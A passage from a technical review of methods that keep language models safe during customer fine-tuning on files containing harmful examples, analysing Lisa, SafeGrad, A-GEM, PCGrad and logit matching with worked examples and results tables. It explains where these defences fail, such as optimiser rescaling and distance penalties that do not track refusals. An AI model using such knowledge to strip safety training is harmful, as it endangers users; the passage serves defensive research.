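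The penalty moves the result towards the middle because it limits how far the long customer block can move the model from its anchor. Once the pull towards the anchor balances the task gradient, further customer steps no longer change the model. Part of the penalty's effect is therefore to restore some of the weight that safety lost in the 100/900 split. A provider could do the same by taking more safety steps, or by raising the safety weight in a mixed batch.

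### What the convergence theorem proves

Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about the two penalised problems. It assumes that both losses are smooth, with a constant L such that moving the weights by some distance changes each gradient by at most L times that distance. It also assumes that the weights keep returning close to some point, and that the losses satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which limits how flat they can be near a critical point. *Proximal alternating minimization and projection methods for nonconvex problems* (2008) used the same condition to analyse related alternating schemes. If ρ is greater than L, the theorem states that the length of

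∇f(s) + ∇h(c)

goes to zero. How fast it does so depends on the shape of the losses.

Huang and colleagues describe the limit as a stationary point of the joint problem, meaning a point where the gradient of f + h is zero. But the theorem adds the safety gradient at s to the task gradient at c, and s and c are different sets of weights. In the worked example this sum is s + (c − 1), which is zero at the settled values for every ρ. It is also zero without a penalty, when the weight jumps between 0 and 1 forever. The gradient of the joint loss at the final weights is 2c − 1, or 1/(1 + 2ρ), which is 1/3 when ρ = 1.

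Beyond this example, any conflict between the customer's data and the safety data leaves a gap at finite ρ. Once the cycle has settled, the safety block's minimum satisfies ∇f(s) = ρ(c − s), so the distance between s and c equals the length of the safety gradient at s divided by ρ. That distance is zero only if both losses are stationary at the same weights, in which case they don't conflict.

Earlier mathematical work supports this. *Compositions and Averages of Two Resolvents* (2010) proves that, for convex losses, alternating proximal steps settle at the minimum of a different function from the total loss. In this function, each loss has its own copy of the weights, and a penalty ties the copies together. Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, found a similar error in federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and a central server combines the results. In FedProx,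 a common method, each device minimises its own loss plus a proximal term, and the server then averages the weights. They proved that if this process converges, its limit is generally not the minimum of the total loss, even for simple least-squares problems. The limit is correct if all the devices' losses have a common minimum.

The error can be harmless. In the simulations in *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021), FedProx did not reach the stationary point of the joint loss but still estimated the underlying quantity accurately. The error probably matters more when a customer file contains harmful examples, because those examples and the safety data train the model to give opposite answers.

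A provider could close the gap by raising ρ as training proceeds. *Proximal Alternating Penalty Algorithms for Constrained Convex Optimization* (2017) uses momentum and a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of cycles to minimise the true sum of two convex losses. In the worked example, setting the penalty equal to the cycle number gives 0.491 and 0.537 after ten cycles without momentum. The early cycles move the parameters most of the way while the penalty is weak, and the later ones bring the two blocks together.

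The theorem also does little to explain the problem that led to *Lisa*. Its proof assumes that each block reaches a stationary point of its penalised loss, so K₁ and K₂ do not appear in the result, and it cannot explain why a 100/900 split does worse than 500/500. The theorem does not show that ρ has to exceed L either. Huang and colleagues say a large ρ is necessary because their bound becomes infinite as ρ falls to L, but the method can still work when the bound fails. In the worked example, L is 1 and the cycle settles just as reliably with ρ = 0.5. They do not estimate L for any of their language models, so a provider cannot use the condition to choose ρ.

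Their plots are better evidence than the theorem because they show both gradients measured at the same weights. With a 100/900 split, the combined gradient fell and then rose under plain alternation, but approached zero with larger values of ρ. This agrees with the example, where a larger ρ narrows the gap.

### Switching at every step

Huang and colleagues cite theoretical support for alternation from *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024). That paper combines a different pair of objectives, ordinary training on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Developers often train on one objective and then the other, and the model partly forgets what it learned first.

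Fernando and colleagues proved that this sequence can fail no matter how long it runs. They constructed a problem with one weight, where training on the preference data lowers the weight and training on the example answers raises it. After equally long stages of DPO and ordinary training, the average of the two losses stays at least 0.257 above its lowest possible value. The two datasets have different inputs, so the failure does not require contradictory answers to the same prompt.

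Their alternative, ALRIGHT, picks an objective at random before every step, choosing DPO with probability λ and ordinary training otherwise. On average, the step then follows the gradient of

λ·(DPO loss) + (1 − λ)·(ordinary loss)

After T steps, the expected gap between this weighted loss and its minimum is at most a constant times log T/√T, which goes to zero as training continues. The proof treats the model as a softmax over fixed features, which makes both losses convex. That description is exact if training changes only the output layer, but it does not cover LoRA on the attention layers, which the experiments used.

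They also tested MAXRIGHT, which trains on whichever objective is currently further from its best achievable value, after weighting. Checking both losses at every step is slow, so the program can check less often. The model stayed close to the desired balance when the program checked at every step, but when it checked only every 1,000 steps, the losses swung widely and the model drifted from that balance.

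The larger experiment used Llama 3 8B, trained with LoRA at three values of λ. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with reference answers from the preference dataset. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, measured general knowledge.

| Method | Answers preferred to the reference (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One objective after the other | 57.2–65.6 | 72.7–73.2 |
| Both objectives at every step | 81.9–88.4 | 72.3–73.5 |
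| ALRIGHT | 85.8–88.3 | 72.7–75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 83.8–86.6 | 72.4–74.2 |

Both forms of alternation easily beat sequential training on preferred answers and roughly matched training on both objectives at once. Training on both at once took up to 58 per cent longer than sequential training, while alternation added little time.

The benefit in quality should carry over to safety and customer data, but most of the time saving would not. Combining DPO and ordinary training in one step is slow because they need different data formats and calculations. A provider's safety and task losses, however, are usually both cross-entropy, so the program can process both kinds of example in one ordinary batch.

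The theorem also supports something closer to mixing than to bi-state optimization, because choosing a dataset at random for each step is the same as mixing with batches that contain only one kind of example. Blocks of 900 steps are closer to the sequential training that Fernando and colleagues argue against, although repeating the cycle prevents the most severe forgetting.

The result depends on how far the weights move before the program switches losses. In the one-weight example, with blocks of 500 steps on each loss, a step size of 0.001 and no penalty, the weight settles at 0.38 and 0.62. With blocks of 50 steps, it settles at 0.49 and 0.51. Shorter blocks remove most of the gap between the two values without a proximal term or a second copy of the weights, so they are the obvious thing to try before adding *Lisa*'s penalty.

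### Lisa's results on sentiment labels

Huang and colleagues tested *Lisa* mainly on their safety-trained Llama 2 7B model, with SST-2 as the customer's task, a 100/900 split and ρ = 1. The table gives averages over harmful ratios of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The retention shares are calculated from those averages and the aligned model's starting score of 33.9.

| Scheme | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) | Retention share |
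|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.3 | 95.3 | 0% |
| Plain alternation | 46.1 | 95.2 | 15% |
| VLGuard's mixing method | 43.3 | 95.3 | 35% |
| *Lisa* | 39.6 | 94.8 | 61% |
| Proximal term without safety data | 32.5 | 87.0 | 110% |

*Lisa* prevented about four times as much of the added harm as plain alternation, while lowering accuracy by less than half a point. Its advantage shrank as the share of harmful examples in the customer's file rose, with the retention share falling from 82 per cent at a harmful ratio of 5 per cent to 51 per cent at 30 per cent. When every customer example was harmful, the harmful score was 44.1, compared with 52.6 for undefended training.

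*Lisa* also worked alongside other defences. In separate runs with 20 per cent harmful data, *Lisa* alone had a harmful score of 38.9, almost the same as filtering the file and then training normally. Combining *Lisa* with filtering lowered the score to 33.7, with accuracy of 94.8 per cent. Another test started from a model trained with Vaccine, a form of safety training that disturbs the model's internal representations to make it more resistant to later changes. The average harmful score was 32.9 with *Lisa* and 46.9 with ordinary fine-tuning.

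Varying ρ at a harmful ratio of 10 per cent gave a fairly smooth trade-off:

| ρ | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 95.4 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 95.9 |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 96.3 |
| 0.5 | 41.7 | 95.9 |
| 1 | 40.9 | 95.1 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 94.6 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 94.5 |

With ρ below 0.1, the penalty made no clear difference. Raising ρ from 1 to 10 lowered the harmful score by 4.6 points. It also lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, which is within the sampling error for 872 test sentences. The default of 1 was therefore probably too low for this task. If ρ were extremely large, the model would stay at its starting point and learn nothing.

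*Lisa* was less safe in longer training runs. With 1,000 customer examples, it had a harmful score of 34.8 and an accuracy of 91.3 per cent. With 5,000 examples and the same number of passes, its harmful score was 40.2 and its accuracy was 94.8 per cent. The smaller file allows only about four cycles of safety and customer training. This pattern would be expected if the model were still moving away from its starting point when training stopped, so some of *Lisa*'s apparent safety on small files may come from stopping early.

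The provider also has to repeat the safety blocks for every customer. *TRACE* (2026) describes a way to alternate in advance. The provider simulates a customer's fine-tuning on its own harmful and ordinary data, freezes the resulting model, and trains a separate safety patch to restore refusals while keeping the task skills. It then repeats the two phases, so it trains the patch on increasingly damaged models. This works only to the extent that the simulated fine-tuning resembles what customers actually do.

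### Arithmetic and the split of steps

On GSM8K, *Lisa* reduced accuracy for two of the three models. With Llama 2, accuracy fell from 22.1 per cent without a defence to 17.9 with *Lisa*, a loss of about a fifth of the correct answers. With Meta's smaller OPT model, it fell from 6.6 to 2.4, while Mistral 7B improved from 24.3 to 28.0. The negligible loss of accuracy on SST-2 is therefore a poor guide to *Lisa*'s effect on harder tasks. Averaged over the three models, the harmful score on GSM8K fell from 51.0 to 36.2.

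Huang and colleagues also varied the split of steps with the penalty in place:

| Safety/customer steps | SST-2: harmful score, plain alternation | SST-2: harmful score, *Lisa* | SST-2: accuracy, *Lisa* | GSM8K: accuracy, *Lisa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000/0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 900/100 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 94.6 | 18.7 |
| 700/300 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 94.5 | 18.2 |
| 500/500 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 94.4 | 17.3 |
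| 300/700 | 46.4 | 39.6 | 94.7 | 15.3 |
| 100/900 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 95.1 | 14.3 |
| 0/1,000 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 86.0 | 4.2 |

On SST-2, the penalty reduced the effect of the split. When the split changed from 900/100 to 100/900, the harmful score rose by 5.6 points with the penalty (*Lisa*) and by 11.1 points without it. This is consistent with the one-weight example, where the penalty keeps a long customer block from moving the weight much further than a short one does.

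On GSM8K, accuracy fell as the number of customer steps rose, although more training on arithmetic would normally help. Huang and colleagues suggest that with few safety steps, the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which is safe but bad at the task. The figures are also noisy. Llama 2 scored 17.9 per cent in the comparison between models but 14.3 per cent here, under the same nominal settings. A provider would still have reason to test several splits on a hard task, because the one with the most customer training may not give the best accuracy.

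### Safety from staying near the start

In *Lisa*'s tests, adding the safety blocks to the proximal term made the model less safe but better at the customer's task. With the proximal term and no safety data, the average harmful score was 32.5, 7.1 points lower than with the full method and slightly lower than before fine-tuning. Accuracy was 87.0 per cent, 7.7 points lower than with the full method.

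The likely reason is that the safety blocks let the anchor move. Without them, according to Huang and colleagues, the proximal term holds the weights near their initial values. The GSM8K result is consistent with this, since accuracy with no safety steps was 4.2 per cent, about the same as with no customer training. Much of *Lisa*'s safety therefore seems to come from limiting how far the model moves. The safety data seems to help choose a direction in which the model can move further and still refuse harmful requests.

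The ablation does not show how much each part contributes, because the two models learned the task to different degrees. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should compare safety methods at a chosen level of task performance. Here, researchers would weaken the penalty in the run without safety data until its accuracy reached about 95 per cent, and then compare harmful scores. If that run's score was still below 39.6, a milder penalty could provide whatever the safety blocks add.

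Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a measurement problem that could affect tasks like SST-2. They fine-tuned small chat models on harmless datasets, some of which called for one-letter or one-word answers. Some of the models then answered safety questions the same way, and Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Huang and colleagues used a different classifier, but their harmful scores could contain a similar error. A penalty that preserves the model's ordinary way of answering would reduce any such error.

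Staying close to the starting weights does not guarantee safety either. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on harmful examples under a strict penalty on its distance from the safety-trained weights. The distance was 0.90 at step 60 and 0.88 at step 600, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. The model became more harmful because its weights changed without moving further from the starting point. Ordinary training on harmless tasks moved the weights more than twice as far. *Lisa* itself did much worse in *Safety Anchor*'s tests than in the original ones.

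This was a harsher test than a typical customer job, because the training pushed towards harm at every step. *Lisa*'s runs mixed harmful examples with a larger number of film reviews, and the penalty slowed both kinds of learning. But the result shows that distance is a crude substitute for safety, because a small move in one direction can remove the refusals while a much larger move in another leaves them intact. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) supports this for harmless data too, by linking the loss of safety to accumulated movement in particular "danger directions".

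## Projecting the customer gradient away from conflict with safety

Gradient projection acts on the direction of each training step, unlike a penalty on distance. The program compares the customer's task gradient with the safety gradient. If they conflict, it removes the part of the task gradient that would raise the safety loss and applies the rest without scaling it down.

### From continual learning to gradient surgery

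The method comes from continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another and should not forget the earlier ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which stores a few examples from each earlier task and lets training on the current task lower the losses on those examples but not raise them. Before each step, GEM takes the inner product of the current gradient with the gradient on each earlier task's examples. If any inner product is negative, the two gradients conflict, and GEM replaces the current gradient with the nearest one that conflicts with no earlier task's gradient.

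GEM was tested on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After five passes over each version in turn, ordinary training averaged 43 per cent accuracy and GEM averaged 89 per cent, the same as a model trained on all the versions shuffled together.

Finding the nearest allowed gradient means solving a small optimisation problem at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, avoided this by pooling the stored examples and constraining only their average loss. With a single constraint, the answer is a one-line formula. If g is the current gradient, m is the gradient on the stored examples and g · m is negative, A-GEM uses

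g − (g · m / ‖m‖²) m

The drawback is that the loss on one earlier task can rise while the average falls. In a safety set, one kind of harm could get worse while the others improve, which is a reason to protect several directions at once.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, brought projection to models that learn several tasks at once. Their method, PCGrad, is symmetric: when two gradients conflict, it projects each away from the other and adds the results. A step along the average of two conflicting gradients still lowers the total loss, so they consider conflict harmful only when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the losses curve sharply. The step then lowers the dominant task's loss less, and raises the other's more, than one would predict from the gradients.

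PCGrad thus aims to minimise the sum of the losses more efficiently. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses, it either reaches that minimum or stalls at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. A provider has a different aim. Some of the conflict comes from harmful examples that the model should never learn, so the provider has little reason to protect the task from the safety gradient. SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, therefore projects only the task gradient. For models that reason at length, *SAVeR²* (2026) instead projects the safety gradient, so that safety training does not damage their reasoning.

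### SafeGrad's update step by step

At each training step SafeGrad does the following:

1. It takes a batch of customer data and computes the task gradient, ∇h.
2. It takes a batch of safety data and computes the safety gradient, ∇f.
3. If ∇h · ∇f is negative, it replaces the task gradient with p = ∇h − (∇h · ∇f / ‖∇f‖²) ∇f. Otherwise p is simply ∇h.
4. It updates the weights: w ← w − η(p + ρ∇f).

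As in mixed-batch training, ρ is the weight on the safety loss and defaults to 1. Step 3 is A-GEM's formula. Step 4 adds a pull towards lower safety loss, which A-GEM lacks. GEM had a similar feature. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found that adding a small constant to the projection favoured updates that helped the earlier tasks.

Suppose a model has two weights, a safety gradient of (1, 2) and a task gradient of (6, −8). The inner product is 6 − 16 = −10, so they conflict. The squared length of the safety gradient is 5, and −10/5 = −2, so the projection adds twice the safety gradient to the task gradient:

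(6, −8) + 2 × (1, 2) = (8, −4)

This vector is perpendicular to the safety gradient, since 8 − 8 = 0. With ρ = 1, adding the safety gradient gives the final update gradient, (9, −2). The table compares it with the alternatives for a step of size 0.01, using the first-order approximation.

| Update | Gradient used | Change in safety loss | Change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient alone | (6, −8) | +0.10 | −1.00 |
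| Plain sum | (7, −6) | +0.05 | −0.90 |
| A-GEM | (8, −4) | 0 | −0.80 |
| SafeGrad | (9, −2) | −0.05 | −0.70 |
| PCGrad | (9.6, −2.8) | −0.04 | −0.80 |

The plain sum raises the safety loss even though it includes the safety gradient at full weight, because the task gradient is more than four times as long. SafeGrad lowers the safety loss but makes less progress on the task.

### An adaptive weight on the safety loss

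The projection adds a multiple of the safety gradient to the task gradient, so the final update is a weighted sum:

p + ρ∇f = ∇h + (ρ + k)∇f

When the two gradients don't conflict, k is zero. Otherwise, it is the absolute value of their cosine multiplied by ‖∇h‖/‖∇f‖, the ratio of their lengths. In the example, k is 2, so SafeGrad took the same step as a weighted sum with a safety weight of 3 instead of 1.

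Earlier work contains the same identity. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes A-GEM as a way of setting importance weights on the two losses. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad amounts to rescaling the losses at every step.

A weighted sum with the right fixed weight on the safety loss can therefore reproduce any single SafeGrad step, but over a whole run the two methods can end in different places. Take the one-weight model used earlier for *Lisa*, with a safety loss of w²/2 and a task loss of (w − 1)²/2. A weighted sum settles at w = 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 for ρ = 1 and 0.25 for ρ = 3. Under SafeGrad, the gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 1, so the projection removes the whole task gradient and only the pull towards 0 remains. At exactly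 0 the safety gradient vanishes, so there is no conflict and SafeGrad takes one ordinary task step. After that, w never moves further from 0 than that one step took it.

The adaptive weight explains this. At w = 0.1 the task gradient is nine times as long as the safety gradient, so k is 9. At w = 0.01, k is 99. SafeGrad weights safety more heavily the closer the model is to the minimum of the safety loss. With exact gradients and very small steps, SafeGrad would bring the model to a stationary point of the safety loss for any positive ρ, and would then learn the task only in ways that kept the safety loss stationary. In that idealised case, ρ determines how quickly the model returns after a disturbance, whereas in a weighted sum ρ determines the final compromise between the two losses.

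The priority for safety is weaker in practice because gradients come from small batches and steps have a finite size. Batch noise also adds some weight to safety, even when the two losses don't conflict on average. When a batch of harmless customer data happens to conflict with a batch of safety data, SafeGrad removes the conflict, but it keeps any chance agreement.

### What AdamW does to the projected gradient

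The guarantee that a small step will not raise the safety loss applies to plain gradient descent, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each entry of the gradient by an estimate of that entry's usual size. On the first step, this makes all the entries the same size. The projected gradient (8, −4) becomes (4, −4), up to an overall scale, and its inner product with the safety gradient (1, 2) is 4 − 8 = −4, so the two conflict again.

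Adding the safety term does not always prevent this. AdamW also rescales the full update gradient (9, −2) to two entries of equal size and opposite sign, so its first step would raise the safety loss despite both safeguards. In this example, ρ would have to exceed 2 to change the sign of the second entry. On later steps the rescaling is less extreme, but AdamW also averages in gradients from earlier batches, which SafeGrad tested against different safety examples.

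Yu and colleagues recommend passing the altered gradient to the optimiser in place of the original. Yi and colleagues plot a cosine of exactly zero after projection, but that describes the gradient before AdamW changes it. A provider who wanted the first-order guarantee could apply the test to AdamW's proposed step instead. Projecting a proposed step of (4, −4) gives (4.8, −2.4), which is again perpendicular to the safety gradient. SafeGrad's harmful scores were low even under AdamW, so the rescaling evidently does not ruin the method, but it does make it harder to credit the result to an exact removal of conflict.

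### How strong the measured conflict is

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the task and safety gradients for customer files with different proportions of harmful examples. The last column is the squared cosine, which is the share of the task gradient's squared length that projection removes.

| Harmful ratio | Cosine | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | none |
| 25% | −0.05 | 0.25% |
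| 50% | −0.09 | 0.81% |
| 75% | −0.13 | 1.69% |
| 100% | −0.16 | 2.56% |

The conflict grows steadily with the harmful ratio, and in a run with 25 per cent harmful data the cosine stayed negative throughout. The cosines are small, but they are not noise around zero, because two random directions in a space of a million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in magnitude.

Even for a wholly harmful file, projection removes less than 3 per cent of the task gradient's squared length, but that part accounts for the whole first-order effect of the task step on the safety loss. Whether removing it matters depends on whether the safety term already offsets that effect. A plain weighted sum lowers the safety loss whenever ρ is greater than k. With ρ = 1, this holds at a cosine of −0.05 unless the task gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient, and at −0.16 unless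 it is more than about six times as long. Yi and colleagues report the cosines but not the lengths, so we cannot tell from their measurements how often projection turned a step that would have raised the safety loss into one that lowered it.

Projection matters more at a safety weight of 0.1, as in the earlier mixing example. At a cosine of −0.05, the plain sum then raises the safety loss once the task gradient is a little more than twice as long as the safety gradient.

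### The KL safety loss

SafeGrad's other component is its safety loss, which is the KL divergence from the aligned starting model, measured on the safety prompts.

The KL loss and cross-entropy have different gradients with respect to the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. In the earlier example, the probability of starting a refusal fell from 0.9 to 0.5. At that point, training on either loss raises the refusal token's logit, but the gradient has size 0.5 for cross-entropy and 0.4 for the KL loss. The KL gradient falls to zero when the probability is back at 0.9, while cross-entropy keeps raising the probability towards 1.

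This changes what the conflict test detects. With cross-entropy, a harmless customer step can conflict just because it does not make refusals more certain, whereas with the KL loss, a step conflicts if it moves the model's answers to the safety prompts further from its original answers. The KL loss in effect penalizes drift, like *Lisa*'s proximal term, but it measures drift in the model's answers instead of its weights. It cannot detect conflict on the first step, when its gradient is zero. It also takes more compute than cross-entropy because it needs an extra pass through the reference model.

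In the main ablation, 10 per cent of the customer's SST-2 file was harmful. With only 10 safety examples, SafeGrad's harmful score was 4.6 with the KL loss and 31.5 with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy needed at least 100 examples to come close to the KL loss's score. With the KL loss and 20 to 200 examples, the harmful score stayed between 3.5 and 3.9, and task accuracy stayed near 94 per cent.

Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to the richer signal that the KL loss takes from each example. A model can also memorise ten refusals, after which their cross-entropy gradient is close to zero and carries little information about refusals in general. The source of the safety answers may also matter, since they came from an enriched version of BeaverTails, whose safe answers made several well-trained models less safe in the mixing experiments.

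At a harmful ratio of 20 per cent, the KL loss kept its lead even with 100 safety examples:

| Scheme | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.1 | 94.4 |
| Mixing in safety examples | 32.7 | 93.8 |
| SafeGrad with cross-entropy | 11.7 | 93.7 |
| SafeGrad with KL loss | 4.4 | 93.5 |

Like replaying a model's own answers, matching the starting model preserves its faults. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected matching old predictions for GEM because it would stop the model from improving at earlier tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured how such matching affects safety. They fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks in turn (code, German summaries and science questions), with 500 safety examples in each job and no projection. One version trained on the written answers with cross-entropy, and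 another matched the starting model's logits on the same examples. The table gives harmful scores and the percentage of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that the models refused, using the test on which each model began with a low refusal rate.

| | Mistral: harmful score | Mistral: harmless prompts refused | Llama 3: harmful score | Llama 3: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
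| No safety data | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| Logit matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Logit matching had a retention share of 131 per cent for Mistral and 103 per cent for Llama 3, and it barely changed how often the models refused harmless prompts. But Mistral still gave unsafe answers to nearly half the harmful prompts, because it had done so from the start. Cross-entropy almost eliminated unsafe answers, but it made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless prompts. Task scores were similar under both losses.

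A provider therefore has good reason to make the fine-tuned model match the starting model when the starting model is well aligned. If the starting model already answers many harmful requests, the provider needs to correct it first or train on better answers than the ones it gives.

### Separating the projection from the safety term

The low harmful scores could come from the projection, the KL loss, or a larger safety weight. Yi and colleagues did not run the KL loss without projection, which would have been the most direct test.

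The closest test of projection is the comparison of mixing with the cross-entropy version of SafeGrad (32.7 against 11.7), but the two methods also weight safety differently. Mixing gave safety a weight of about 0.1, based on its share of the examples, whereas SafeGrad takes a batch of safety data at every step and gives its average loss a weight of 1. Weighting safety about ten times as heavily could explain some or all of the 21-point improvement.

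The sweep of ρ gives indirect evidence. Between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 100, the harmful score fell only from 4.4 to a low of 3.4, while task accuracy fell from 93.9 to 92.8. The gain in safety is about the size of the sampling error. The one-weight example predicts this flat response, since ρ does not determine where SafeGrad ends up. The response would also be flat if the KL term were strong enough on its own at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 100, the projection's extra weight is small compared with the fixed weight unless the task gradient is hundreds of times longer than the safety gradient, so that run may be close to a test of the KL loss alone. Its results were about as good as the others, but it is not a clean test because the KL gradient is very short while the model is near its starting point.

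Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested projection and a safety term in separate runs. They gave Llama 2 7B its safety training, then fine-tuned it on three tasks with 10 per cent harmful data and a safety set one-twentieth the size of the task data. A-GEM used only projection, while Dark Experience Replay (DER) used only a safety term, which matches the safety-trained model's logits on safety prompts. The table shows harmful scores averaged over three sets of test prompts.

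| Scheme | GSM8K | SST-2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Projection only (A-GEM) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Mixing with cross-entropy | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Logit matching only (DER) | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Projection alone prevented most of the harm, even though it never trains on the safety data. But logit matching did better on all three tasks, and plain mixing did better on two. Task accuracy was within 2.5 points of the undefended model's in every case.

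Alssum and colleagues suggest that projection struggles when the objectives contradict each other. Another, simpler explanation is that A-GEM is designed to stop each step from raising the safety loss but has no way to lower it afterwards. Any rise that occurs despite the test, because of a finite step, an unrepresentative batch or the optimiser's rescaling, stays in the model unless a later customer step happens to reverse it. Both SafeGrad's safety term and logit matching would correct such errors.

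With no harmful examples in the file, projection alone (A-GEM) was nearly as good as logit matching (DER). On GSM8K, it cut the harmful score from 66.0 to 0.9, compared with 0.5 for DER. A-GEM changes only gradients that conflict with safety, so some must have conflicted, despite Yi and colleagues' finding that clean customer data does not conflict with safety. An average cosine of 0.02 is compatible with many batches conflicting, and arithmetic may conflict with safety more than sentiment labels do.

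SafeGrad's main attraction is that its harmful score hardly rises with the harmful ratio. DER, which matches logits without projection, has much the same property. On GSM8K, its harmful score was 2.3, 3.5 and 4.8 with 10, 20 and 30 per cent harmful data. But the matching has to be done on safety prompts. Another method in the same tests matched the model's internal representations on the customer's own examples, and its score rose from 2.7 to 55.6 when the harmful ratio went from 10 to 20 per cent. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also uses a KL penalty without projection, as the starting point of an ablation, but it too applies the penalty to the customer's data.

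In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared a KL penalty without projection, projection without a safety term, and mixing at several weights. In one setting, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep its other behaviour aligned, using about 300 examples of good conduct. Mixing at the ordinary weight did not help. A higher weight did, but it reduced performance on the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. In the other setting, Gemma 2B learned arithmetic from examples in which the user was always right, and became more willing to confirm users' mistakes. Projection gave the best trade-off there, though the results varied widely over six runs.

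Based on these experiments, most of SafeGrad's benefit probably comes from the safety term rather than projection when the customer's file contains harmful examples. Projection has a clear effect and sometimes gives the best results, but a provider could reasonably start with the KL loss at a fixed weight, then add projection if the harmful score is still too high.

### Whether a tuned fixed weight would do as well

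Researchers in multi-task learning have debated a broader version of this question. Two papers from 2022 found that, in fair comparisons, PCGrad and similar methods did no better than simple weighted sums of the task losses.

Kurin and colleagues summed the task losses with equal weights and added standard ways of preventing overfitting, such as weight decay and early stopping. They compared this plain sum with specialised optimisers on image and robot-control tasks, and no specialised method consistently did better. PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum on a face-recognition benchmark with 40 tasks, but only 30 per cent slower on a street-scene benchmark. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods may work partly by stopping short of the joint minimum, much as early stopping does. They also acknowledge that the plain sum may underperform in settings they did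 not try.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the task weights instead. They trained models to translate English into two languages at once, and traced the best trade-offs by varying each language's share of the training data. PCGrad and the other specialised methods fell on the same trade-off curve, both in the training losses and in the test results for the larger datasets. In most runs, the weights implied by these methods barely changed during training. When one language had little data, a well-chosen fixed weight did better on the test set than any of the specialised methods.

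They trace many of the reported gains to poorly tuned baselines. Choosing the learning rate from a coarse grid of three values caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so repeating a run with several seeds does not show that a new method is better. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) similarly reduced a 16 per cent rate of unsafe responses by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

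*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) instead criticizes PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step and a convergence guarantee only for two tasks. These limitations matter less for SafeGrad, which has exactly two losses and a clear objective in step 3, to make the smallest change to the task gradient that removes the conflict.

The criticism about tuning applies more directly. SafeGrad is a weighted sum of the task and safety gradients, with a weight that changes during training. The mixing baseline in Yi and colleagues' experiments had a low fixed weight, determined by the size of the safety set. A fair test would compare SafeGrad with the KL loss at several fixed weights.

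A weight that changes during training may still be more useful here than in translation. Xin and colleagues knew what data they had and wanted their models to learn all of it, whereas a provider does not know how much of a customer's file is harmful. The best fixed weight for a clean file may be too low for a file with 25 per cent harmful examples. SafeGrad's weight rises with the conflict between gradients, so the provider does not have to find a new value for each customer. Setting a limit on the safety loss is another way to let the weight adapt.

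A high fixed weight might also work for every customer. At ρ = 100, SafeGrad lost only about a point of accuracy on SST-2, and projection can only add to the weight on safety. If training with the KL loss alone lost as little accuracy, the provider could set a high weight once and skip the projection. But SST-2 is an easy task, and *Lisa*'s results on arithmetic are a reason not to rely on it. A test of a high fixed weight would need to include a task that is hard to learn.

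## Protecting a set of safety directions and keeping it up to date

SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, protects one direction at each step, the average safety gradient of a single batch. A task update can raise the safety loss on one kind of harm without conflicting with this average. Suppose a model has three weights and the safety data covers two kinds of harm, with a safety gradient of (1, 0, 0) for fraud and (0, 1, 0) for weapons. A task gradient of (−4, 4, 2) has an inner product of zero with their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), so SafeGrad leaves it unchanged. Yet a task step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the safety loss on fraud by 0.04 and lowers the loss on weapons by the same amount.

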